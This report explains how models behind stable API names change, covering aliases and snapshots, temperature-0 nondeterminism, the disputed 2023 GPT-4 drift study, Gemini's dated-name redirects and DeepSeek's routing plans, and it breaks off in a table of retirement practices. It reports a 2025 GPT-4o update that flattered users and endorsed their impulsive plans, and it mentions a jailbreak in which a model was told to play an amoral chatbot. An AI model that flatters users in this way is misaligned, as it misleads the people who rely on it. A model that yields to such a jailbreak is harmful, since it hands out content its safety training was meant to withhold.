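# Model version drift behind stable API names, and how to verify which AI model was tested

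## What a model name refers to and why a checker needs to know

Most people who use a large language model never have a copy of it. They send text to a company's servers through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another), name the model they want, and receive text back. The name is usually all they know about what produced the answer. The company running the servers can retrain the model, add instructions to it, screen its answers or move it to other machines without changing the name. Drift is any change in the output users get under the same model name, whatever the cause.

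Drift is a particular problem for people who test models. A developer (the company that trained a model) normally publishes its own test results under the model's name, and a checker (an outside party) may then run the same tests. Suppose the developer reports that its model refused 95% of a set of harmful requests, but a checker who sends the same requests to the same name a month later gets 85%. The developer's figure may have been wrong, the two may have used different methods (such as a stricter rule for what counts as a refusal), or the model behind the name may have changed. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that when a test of a fixed system fails to replicate, the cause can only be an error or a difference in method. If the system may also have changed, the checker can't tell which of the three happened.

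In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 18 published studies that had used OpenAI's models. They could run only five and fully reproduced none. These counts alone don't show how many of these failures came from model drift and how many from problems in the studies themselves.

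### One request, layer by layer

A model's configuration is everything that shapes its answers. To test a model, the checker sends a prompt to an endpoint, which is one model name at one host. A host is a company that runs a model and sells access to it, whether or not it trained the model.

Some names refer to a snapshot, which is the model's weights (its learned numbers) as the developer saved them at one moment. Other names are aliases, which the host can point at a newer snapshot at any time. OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` follows the model currently in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots behind it in June, August and October 2026. A checker who wants the model to stay the same will pin it by requesting a snapshot instead of an alias.

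You can't reliably tell from the form of a model name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the newest dated snapshot of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same form, is a fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page likewise lists the undated `gpt-6-astra` as the default snapshot.

Next, a router picks the machines to handle the request. The choice can depend on the user's region or account, or on whether the host is testing a new version on some customers, so two people can reach different configurations at the same time. The host may also put its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got the model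 Grok with an altered system prompt.

A developer can change a model's weights through further training and keep its name. In April 2025, users noticed that OpenAI's GPT-4o had become oddly agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update and rolled it back within four days, and the model was called "GPT-4o" the whole time. A host can also quantize the weights, which means storing them at lower numerical precision. This saves memory and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, but it can alter the outputs. *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (Zhang, Foerster and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of hosts cutting costs by serving slightly different models from the ones they advertise, and notes that buyers have no standard way to check.

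Running a model's weights takes serving software and hardware, and hosts change both. On February 3, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software, and said the weights had not changed. Other changes clearly affect results. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on September 22, 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had degraded its understanding of images. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Image tests run on September 23 and September 26 would have used different configurations under the same model name.

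Sampling settings control how the software picks words from the model's output. A checker can set some of them in the request, but a setting may be unavailable or have no effect. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature (the setting that controls randomness). OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many hosts, warns that it ignores temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, so setting it to 0 in a script that calls the model through OpenRouter has no effect.

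Finally, safety classifiers, which are separate models or filters, may screen the request or the answer and block it. In a test of refusals, this layer can matter as much as the weights, because an outside tester may count both a block by the classifier and a refusal by the model as "refused".

Every layer behind an alias can change without a new name. Under a pinned name, the host usually promises to keep the weights fixed, and whether the other layers can change depends on the host's terms. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model name, but lists the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic as infrastructure that can change, occasionally with small effects on behaviour. This report uses "configuration" in a wider sense that includes this infrastructure, so Anthropic's promise covers only part of it.

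### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Even if every layer stays put, a checker may not get the same answer twice. One reason is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

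Here $T$ is the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. If there were only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would have a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make a model's answers repeatable in practice, though it should. The standard demonstration is in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They gave an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

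The root cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this by rounding each sum to a whole number. Adding 100.4 and 0.4 gives 101, and adding 0.5 to that gives 102. Adding 0.4 and 0.5 first gives 1, and adding 100.4 to that gives 101. A language model does an enormous number of such additions for every token, and although its rounding is finer, the order can still change the result.

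Thinking Machines argue that the order of addition changes between requests because the batch size changes. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software splits up the sums differently for a small batch than for a large one. The answer a checker receives therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel threads on a graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines quote that explanation and disagree, because multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that are identical to the last bit, even though the GPU uses parallel threads. When they rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers came out identical, which is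 strong evidence for their explanation.

The rewritten routines that make output repeatable are slower. In a test on a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 with the better of two repeatable versions. The routines also still depend on the type of GPU, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes, so a checker and a developer on different hardware can still get different text.

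Effects this small can change a test score substantially. Yuan and colleagues ran four small open-weight models at temperature 0 under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on the AIME'24 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared. On MATH500, a much larger set of problems, the standard deviation with BF16 was only about 1 point, so much of the variation on AIME'24 probably comes from its having just 30 questions.

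Runs diverge where two candidate tokens have nearly equal probabilities. In one pair of runs examined by Yuan and colleagues, the model's next token was "know" in the first run, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second run it was "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". A model that reasons at length before answering then generates thousands more tokens that depend on that word.

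One altered answer, or a gap of a few points on a short test, doesn't prove that the model changed. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a test many times at a temperature above zero and reporting the mean with error bars. To find out whether an endpoint has changed, a checker can collect two sets of outputs and apply a two-sample test, a statistical test of whether both sets come from the same distribution.

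Some APIs make this easier by returning log probabilities (logprobs), the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each likely token. Logprobs can reveal a change too small to alter any word of the output, but they also vary even when the prompt stays the same. When Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the logprobs moved up and down around an average, so a checker has to compare averages here as well. Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, return no logprobs.

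### Claims that stay attached to a system

Auditing an ordinary program is easier because the auditor can publish a hash of it with the findings. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file does. Anyone with a copy of the program can compute its hash and see whether the findings apply to that copy. Git, the system most programmers use to keep track of versions, labels every saved version by a hash of its contents. It also has branches, which are named pointers that move to the newest version, so nobody expects an audit of a branch to stay valid for long. An alias is much like a branch. A pinned model name is supposed to be like a hash, but users never receive the model's files, so they can't compute a hash to check it. Unless the host supplies some kind of proof, they have to trust the host that the name still refers to the same model.

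Ristea and Mavroudis define terms for describing this gap. A *resolution* is a mapping from identifiers to configurations, $r: \mathcal{I} \to \mathcal{S} \cup \{\bot\}$. It takes a name and returns the system the name refers to, or $\bot$ if it refers to nothing. The resolution has *referential stability* for a name over some context if every observation in that context leads to the same configuration. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these, so a name that is stable for one customer over an afternoon may be unstable for everyone over a year.

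A claim about a model is *bound* if the model's name is stable over the whole context in which people mean to rely on the claim, and leads to an actual configuration. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. An unbound claim may still be true. The developer's 95% refusal rate may have been right for the system it tested, but nobody can use the name to get back to that system and check. If a retired model's name always returns an error, the name is stable by this definition, but every claim made under it is unbound because the name doesn't lead to a configuration.

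Taken literally, the definition would count hardly any name as stable, because Ristea and Mavroudis include hardware in the configuration, and a large service may well send two successive requests to different machines. They soften this by calling a name unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. What counts as material probably depends on the claim. A change of batch size that switches the model's answer about Feynman's birthplace from Queens to New York City 8 times in 1,000 hardly affects a claim about refusals, whereas a new safety classifier could overturn that claim even if the weights stay the same. Ristea and Mavroudis also found that OpenAI's backend identifiers keep changing under dated names, but this finding calls for caution because a new identifier need not mean a material change.

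### Three questions about identity

"Is it the same model?" can mean three different things, and evidence that settles one of them may say nothing about the others.

A checker may want to know whether an endpoint returns today what it returned last month under the same model name. This is the easiest question to investigate without help, because the checker can save outputs and compare them with later ones. The comparison can't detect changes made before the checker began saving outputs.

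A checker may instead want to know whether a model is the same *across hosts*. Several companies often sell access to one model, and customers assume that a result from one host holds at another. Anthropic has promised this for its dated snapshots, describing those with the same date as "identical across all platforms". But a host may add its own system prompt or filter, and it may quantize a model whose weights are openly published. The checker needs a trustworthy reference for comparison, such as the developer's own API or, if the developer has published the weights, a copy run on the checker's own machines.

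The hardest thing to establish is whether the model on sale is the one the developer tested. Developers do much of their testing before release, and they sometimes give outside auditors early access too. Even if a checker shows that an endpoint hasn't changed since launch and that every host serves it faithfully, the published scores may have come from an earlier configuration with different weights or without the classifiers. Outputs saved after launch can't settle this, so the checker needs the developer to provide a detailed record of the tested configuration, outputs from the original test, or access to the tested system.

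## GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 behaved very differently, but the reported drop in accuracy at recognising prime numbers is poor evidence that the model had lost an ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a July paper from Stanford University and the University of California, Berkeley, reported that this accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. Headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The figures seemed to confirm what many users had complained about that spring and summer, that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had become worse since its release in March.

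### What the study compared

The researchers had studied this kind of change before. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) proposed a way to estimate shifts in commercial machine-learning APIs. *HAPI* (2022), which they wrote with three colleagues, is a large collection of these APIs' answers over time. Both covered simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

In mid-2023, OpenAI's API offered a March and a June snapshot of both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The researchers gave the same tasks to all four. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to a low 0.1. The July paper had four tasks, and a revision dated October 31, 2023 had eight:

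- deciding whether each of 1,000 numbers is prime
- counting the "happy numbers" in a short interval (500 questions)
- responding to 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer
- answering 1,506 questions from public opinion polls
- solving 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode
- answering questions that take several look-ups in Wikipedia, using a popular software package called LangChain
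- answering questions from the US medical licensing exam
- solving 467 visual puzzles, written out as grids of numbers

A number is happy if replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits, over and over, eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. These are the results in the October version:

| Task and measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
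|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite: correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers: correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions: answered | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Opinion polls: answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Programming: accepted as written | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia look-ups: exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |
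| Medical exam: correct | 86.6% | 82.1% | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles: exact match | 24.6% | 27.2% | 10.9% | 14.3% |

Random variation can't explain the large differences. The researchers ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on the opinion polls. Between runs, 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers changed, as did 7.0% of the June snapshot's, but 27% of answers differed between the two snapshots. However, GPT-4's gain of under three points on the visual puzzles may be due to chance.

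GPT-4's scores on the medical exam and the visual puzzles hardly changed. This is consistent with *ChatLog* (2023), a separate project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and, as Chen and colleagues note, found mostly small shifts, below 5%, on common benchmarks. The large changes were on other tasks, and several of them depended on how the researchers had built the test.

### Why 2.4% became 51%

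All 500 numbers in the July test were prime, so the right answer was always "yes". Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton University, pointed this out within days. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they tested the same snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June GPT-4 called almost all of them composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that none of the four snapshots was really testing for primes and that each mostly gave a default answer.

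A test that contains only primes can't tell a default answer from real skill. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on it, and a model that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither knows anything about the numbers. On a balanced test, with equal numbers of primes and composites, the score is the average of the two halves:

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{accuracy on primes}+\text{accuracy on composites}\right)$$

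Both of these models would then score 50%. For the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. The table compares their results for GPT-4 with three simple rules.

| | Primes | Composites | Balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answer "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Answer "composite" only if the last digit is even or 5 | 100% | 67% | 84% |
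| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The scores on primes are the same as in July. Only the rest of the test changed, which reduced the measured fall from 95 points to 33. The June snapshot answered "composite" to nearly 99% of questions, so its 51% is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

The March result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 got 70% of the composites right, which doesn't look like a model that calls every number prime. But the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed every number with a factor below 30, so the last digit wouldn't give away the answer. Chen and colleagues kept them, and about 67% of the composites in their range end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who looked only at the last digit would have scored 84% on their test, the same as the March GPT-4.

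That match doesn't prove that GPT-4 was using the last digit. Chen and colleagues read eight randomly chosen answers, seven of which were correct, and judged its reasoning "mostly sound". The last-digit rule also gets those seven right, because five of the numbers were primes, one was even and one ended in 5. The eighth number was 4323, which is divisible by 3, but GPT-4 called it prime, which is also the rule's answer.

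The written-out reasoning is mixed evidence of whether the March snapshot could test for primes. For 19997, it listed every prime up to 139 and then stated that none of them divides it. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that the model only appeared to carry out the check. When Chen and colleagues asked again, the model wrote out a quotient for nearly all of those primes, which looks much more like real work. But with 4323 it wrote that dividing by 3 gives "1441 with a remainder" and that dividing by 11 gives 393 with a remainder. Both quotients are correct, but neither division leaves a remainder. So the March GPT-4 had some ability to test for primes, though probably much less than 97.6% or even 84% suggests, and most of the fall in accuracy reflects a change in GPT-4's default answer.

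### The response to "think step by step"

The prompts in both mathematics tasks asked for *chain-of-thought* reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps before answering. The March GPT-4 wrote out its steps, but the June GPT-4 mostly didn't. On the prime questions, GPT-4's average reply fell from 638 characters in March to 3.9 in June, about the length of "[No]".

To measure how much this mattered, Chen and colleagues also ran the questions without the instruction to think step by step:

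| GPT-4 | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, March | 59.6% | 84.0% |
| Primes, June | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, March | 27.0% | 83.6% |
| Happy numbers, June | 32.0% | 35.2% |

The happy-number results are the better evidence, because a model can't score well on them by always giving the same answer. About a third of the intervals contained exactly one happy number, so a model that always answered "one" would have scored about 33%. The June GPT-4 answered "one" about three-quarters of the time and scored 35%. The March GPT-4 scored 84%, so it must have worked out many of the answers. However, the large gap appeared only when the prompt asked for steps and the June snapshot didn't write any. Without that instruction, the March snapshot did slightly worse than the June one.

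GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In March it often wrote "[No]" and then reasoned that the number was prime, and the researchers counted the first answer. In June it usually reasoned before answering, which raised its score.

These results show that one way of asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning had stopped working. To show that the June snapshot *couldn't* count happy numbers, someone would have to try many other prompts and see them all fail.

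### Code that failed because of its wrapping

In the programming task, the prompt asked for code only. The researchers sent each reply unedited to LeetCode's automatic judge, which runs a program against a set of tests. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% (26 problems) to 10% (5 problems).

The June GPT-4 had started to put three backtick characters and the word "python" before its code, and three more backticks after it. Chat programs use these marks to display code neatly, but they aren't valid Python, so the judge rejected programs that would otherwise have passed. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and ran the code again:

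| | As written | After removing extra text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

By this measure, the June GPT-4 wrote better code than the March version, solving 35 problems instead of 26, but it was worse at following the instruction to write only code. A person reading the replies in a chat window would have preferred the June version, while a company whose software ran them automatically would have found that most of them failed.

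Chen and colleagues came to think that weaker instruction following explained many of the changes, and they built a separate test for it. The largest drop was on a request to answer "yes or no" in square brackets, where GPT-4's success rate fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. The June snapshot used the brackets but wrote "[Yes]" instead of "[yes]", which the researchers counted as a failure. A program that checks for the exact string "[yes]" would also reject that reply, but few people would say the model had stopped following the instruction.

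Other drops are harder to dismiss. GPT-4 complied with an instruction not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. It succeeded at describing something using only words that begin or end with a given letter 55% of the time in March and 10% in June, although this test had only 20 prompts. The June GPT-4 was about as good as the March one at adding a comma after each word and at removing quotation marks, but it was 24 points less accurate when a prompt asked for both.

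Formatting could also make the newer model look better. In the Wikipedia task, LangChain required replies in a fixed format and returned an error if it couldn't parse them. The March GPT-4 scored 1.2%, partly because it wrote some correct answers in the wrong format. The rise to 37.8% in June therefore probably overstates how much the model improved at answering the questions.

### Capability and behaviour

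Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection was that the study had measured behaviour (what a model does in response to a particular prompt), but readers had taken it as a measure of capability (what the model is able to do). A model can have a capability without showing it every time. They argued that models get their capabilities from pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, which takes months for the largest models and companies don't repeat. Fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage, strongly affects behaviour, and companies do it regularly. So one should expect a model's behaviour to change between snapshots and its capabilities to stay mostly the same.

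This argument is based on how companies usually build models, and OpenAI didn't publish everything it had changed. But it did say in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) that it had fine-tuned the June snapshots to produce structured requests to other software. That fits the argument, and so does the improvement in GPT-4's code once the extra text was gone.

The revised paper addressed part of the criticism by including the composites and the cleaned-up code, and it cited Narayanan and Kapoor's finding about default answers as similar to its own. Zaharia also confirmed that he and his coauthors weren't accusing OpenAI of deliberately making the model worse to save money, which some users believed it had done. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether the models were getting better or worse. But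 the revised paper still reported that performance on some tasks had become substantially worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also largely kept to their position. In a talk on October 4, 2023, they again said that there was no evidence of lost capability and that slightly different prompts were now needed to bring it out.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability, because people spend a lot of effort finding prompts that work, and software built on those prompts can break. The study's explanation, weaker instruction following, is also a claim about behaviour. Its results support the claim that the changes were large and mattered to users but, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, don't show a loss of capability.

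In the safety test, the March snapshot of GPT-4 answered 21% of the sensitive questions when the researchers asked them plainly, and the June snapshot answered 5%. When they put the same questions inside a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training) that told the model to play an amoral chatbot, the March snapshot answered 78% and the June snapshot 31%. The June snapshot was clearly harder to misuse in these two ways, but the 5% measures its behaviour under one kind of prompt and is weak evidence of what the model was able to produce.

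### Two snapshots, one alias

The researchers compared two snapshots, `gpt-4-0314` and `gpt-4-0613`, both of which OpenAI was offering when they wrote the paper. The column headings "March 2023" and "June 2023" make it look as if they had tested one model twice, three months apart. A difference between the snapshots doesn't show that either one changed after its release. Later studies have monitored single endpoints for such changes, with much cheaper tests.

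The study shows what happened to people who used the alias `gpt-4`. OpenAI announced on June 13 that the alias would move to the June snapshot on June 27. A program that requested `gpt-4` with a step-by-step prompt, or directly ran code the model wrote, could work on June 26 and fail a few days later even though no one had edited the program. Its owner could avoid this by pinning `gpt-4-0314`. In an update on July 20, the day after press coverage of the study, OpenAI acknowledged that a new version might perform worse on some tasks and gave this as its reason for offering pinned names. It also promised not to make changes to a pinned model that "impact the outputs", a promise the study didn't test.

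The title also mentions ChatGPT, but the researchers tested the models through the API. OpenAI could have used different instructions or a different snapshot in the ChatGPT app, so the results can't confirm what people had noticed there.

The researchers published their prompts and the models' responses, so others could check the prime-number result in detail. Repeating the experiment is harder because OpenAI is retiring the models. According to its *Deprecations* page, the company shut down `gpt-4-0314` on March 26, 2026, and scheduled `gpt-4-0613` to follow on October 23.

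## Dated snapshots that were redirected or retired

On May 6, 2025, Google redirected `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, the dated name for a March snapshot of its best model at the time, to a newer snapshot, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`. Developers who had pinned the March name began to receive answers from the newer snapshot. Pinning was supposed to prevent this kind of break, which users of the `gpt-4` alias had experienced in June 2023.

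### Three models under one dated name

Google's API changelog (2026) gives most of the dates. Google released the March snapshot on March 25 as a free experimental model, `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, and on April 4 as a paid preview under the name it later redirected. On June 26 it redirected that name again, along with `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, to the general release, `gemini-2.5-pro`. It scheduled the preview names to shut down on December 2.

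| Period in 2025 | Model behind `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | Days |
|---|---|---|
| April 4 to May 6 | March snapshot | 32 |
| May 6 to June 26 | May snapshot | 51 |
| June 26 to December 2 | General release | 159 |

On this schedule, the name led to the March snapshot for about 13% of the time it was in service.

Google announced the first redirect only on the day it happened. At the end of *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, a developer blog post mostly about the model's coding skills, Kilpatrick (2025) wrote that the old name now pointed to the new version, "so no action is required to use the improved model". Willison, in a note of the same title published that day, admitted rushing out a software update to support the new name before reading that far. The same-day notice also gave nobody a chance to finish a test on the March snapshot.

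On May 9, Google also revised the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which describes the model's limitations and safety performance. The card's title has no snapshot date. A checker who tested the March snapshot in April and looked up the card in late May would probably have compared the results with figures for a different model.

### How users could tell

The clearest evidence of the redirect was the `modelVersion` field, which the Gemini API returns with every response. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a user posted a response to a request for the March snapshot, and the field named the May snapshot. The user had assumed that an unavailable name would produce an error, and had spent hours looking for a mistake in their own code. The field shows only what the host reports, but a host has little reason to report a redirect that didn't happen, and this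 one matched the announcement.

Users could still reach the March snapshot in two ways, one of which was the free experimental name. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user who checked that name on May 7 found that `modelVersion` still gave the March name. Google's *Experimental models* allowed the company to swap an experimental model "without prior notice", but Google swapped the paid preview instead. Free access to the snapshot ended soon afterward, when Google paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand.

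The other route was Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, where the same dated name still returned the old model. To avoid relying on the metadata, a developer in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* compared outputs at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable. On Vertex AI, the text, logprobs and token counts for `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` matched those for the experimental name and differed completely from those for the May snapshot. The match is stronger evidence than the difference, because one model can give different answers even at temperature 0, but two different models are very unlikely to produce the same text with the same logprobs. The developer didn't report how many prompts they tested.

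So one dated name led to different models at two services run by the same company, and this may have corrupted at least one public benchmark. The same developer pointed to a test of how well models remember long stories. The March snapshot had scored 90% on 120,000-token texts under its experimental name, but the score listed for its preview version was now nearly identical to the May snapshot's lower score. If the developer was right that the redirect caused this, the benchmark listed the May model's result under the March model's name.

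Users' impressions of quality are weaker evidence. In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the May snapshot's answers had become less detailed and less correct and now resembled those of the general release. A reply confirmed that Google had redirected the name, so this customer had noticed a real change. But another user reported a subtle shift in the May snapshot on June 19, a week before the redirect. Google had originally planned to withdraw the snapshot on June 19, so that user may have been expecting a change.

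### The developers' objections and Google's replies

Developers disagreed about whether the May snapshot was worse. Some praised its code or found that it followed instructions better. Others reported that their internal tests now failed, or that it muddled long documents. *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro* reports that Google partly conceded the criticism in June, when Kilpatrick described the next version as closing the gap on "03-25 regressions".

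Developers had taken the date in the name to identify a particular model and had built prompts and tests around it. Their main complaint was that the name now led to a different model, and it would have applied even if the new model had been better at everything. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, one developer argued that removing a model without warning is bad, but quietly redirecting its name is worse, because people's software then runs on a model whose behaviour they can't anticipate. The maker of the trauma survivors' app wanted Google to restore settings that had let it handle sensitive content. The cause of that app's problem may have been a safety filter and not the weights, and Techzine reported that Google knew of the problem but hadn't explained it.

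Google replied to the main thread after eight days. It said it had heard the feedback on "dated model stability and versioning" and would take it into account, but it didn't promise to keep dated names fixed.

Google did give notice before the second redirect. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), posted in early June, set June 19 as the end date for the May snapshot. One user objected that switching would mean re-running several baselines at a cost of thousands of dollars, and another asked for an extra month. Google delayed the redirect by one week.

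### An alias that moved: GPT-4o in April 2025

Eleven days before the first Gemini redirect, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that it soon had to roll back. The model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a post of May 2, 2025, OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Automated tests and trials with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

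On April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Within a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with the changed system prompt, and then the old model again. Someone who tested it on April 26 could not have repeated the test on April 30. The surviving evidence consists of saved conversations and OpenAI's own account.

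This was a much smaller breach of expectations than Google's. By its own count, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch, and nobody had reason to think that the name in ChatGPT referred to one fixed model. Not pinning ChatGPT's users to a version also had an advantage, because the rollback of the faulty one reached all of them in about a day.

### What retirement does to evidence

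A host can also switch a model off. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI told users of Codex, its models for writing code, that it would shut off access on March 23. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that about a hundred academic papers had used Codex. No one could have repeated that work in three days, and outsiders would have had no way to repeat it after the shutdown.

Retiring a model doesn't make earlier results false, and some checks remain possible if the researchers saved the model's answers. In the dispute over GPT-4, saved answers were enough to re-run the June snapshot's code without the extra formatting. Testing the model on composite numbers required new answers, which Narayanan and Kapoor could get only because OpenAI still offered the model.

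After protests, OpenAI said it would keep Codex available through its Researcher Access Program. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that OpenAI would decide who counted as a researcher and had promised access only for a limited time. This is awkward for someone checking results, who may want the old model to dispute something the developer has published.

A checker can at least tell when a model has been shut down. If requests are redirected instead, a checker who doesn't look at the metadata gets a plausible score from the wrong model and may conclude that the developer's figure was wrong.

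### DeepSeek's change of plan

The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2026) announced on September 10, 2026 that from September 14 it would route all requests for `deepseek-v4-pro` to a newer model, V4.1-Flash, until it released V4.1-Pro, but it reversed the decision before the change took effect. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post by Yotta Labs, which sells access to models, quotes DeepSeek's revised documentation, under which V4 Pro stays available after September 14 with billing unchanged.

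DeepSeek's email to customers, which lionkor (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*, posted online, justified the plan by claiming that V4.1-Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics". DeepSeek's own benchmark results, as Yotta Labs lists them, are more mixed:

| Benchmark | V4 Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 62.7 | 74.2 |
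| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert knowledge) | 42.7 | 36.8 |

Under the original plan, anyone trying to reproduce V4 Pro's score of 42.7 on Humanity's Last Exam would have got about 37. Users had a similar worry about safety. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) cites a maker of education software who has to repeat a content-safety review after each upgrade, because each new model differs from the last in how closely it follows the safety instructions.

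DeepSeek carried out the rest of the September announcement by retiring V4-Flash and routing its name, `deepseek-v4-flash`, to V4.1-Flash, which has a different architecture and nearly twice as many weights. DeepSeek had treated its undated names like aliases before. In August, it launched the general release of V4-Pro with "model names unchanged" from the preview. On October 17, according to Yotta Labs, it put a new snapshot behind `deepseek-flash`, raising the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 36.8 to 42.6.

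These changes hinder verification less than Google's because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, noted in August that anyone could download the April version of V4-Pro and the July version of V4-Flash. According to Yotta Labs, V4-Flash runs on two high-end GPUs, so someone checking a result could still test the model after DeepSeek retired it from the API.

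### Notice periods and expired names

The large American hosts now differ most in what happens after a model's end date. At OpenAI and Anthropic, a request for a retired model fails. Google's practice varies by service and, within the Gemini API, by model.

| Host | Notice before retirement | After the end date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Varies: three days for Codex in 2023, three months for the GPT-4.5 preview in 2025 | The request fails |
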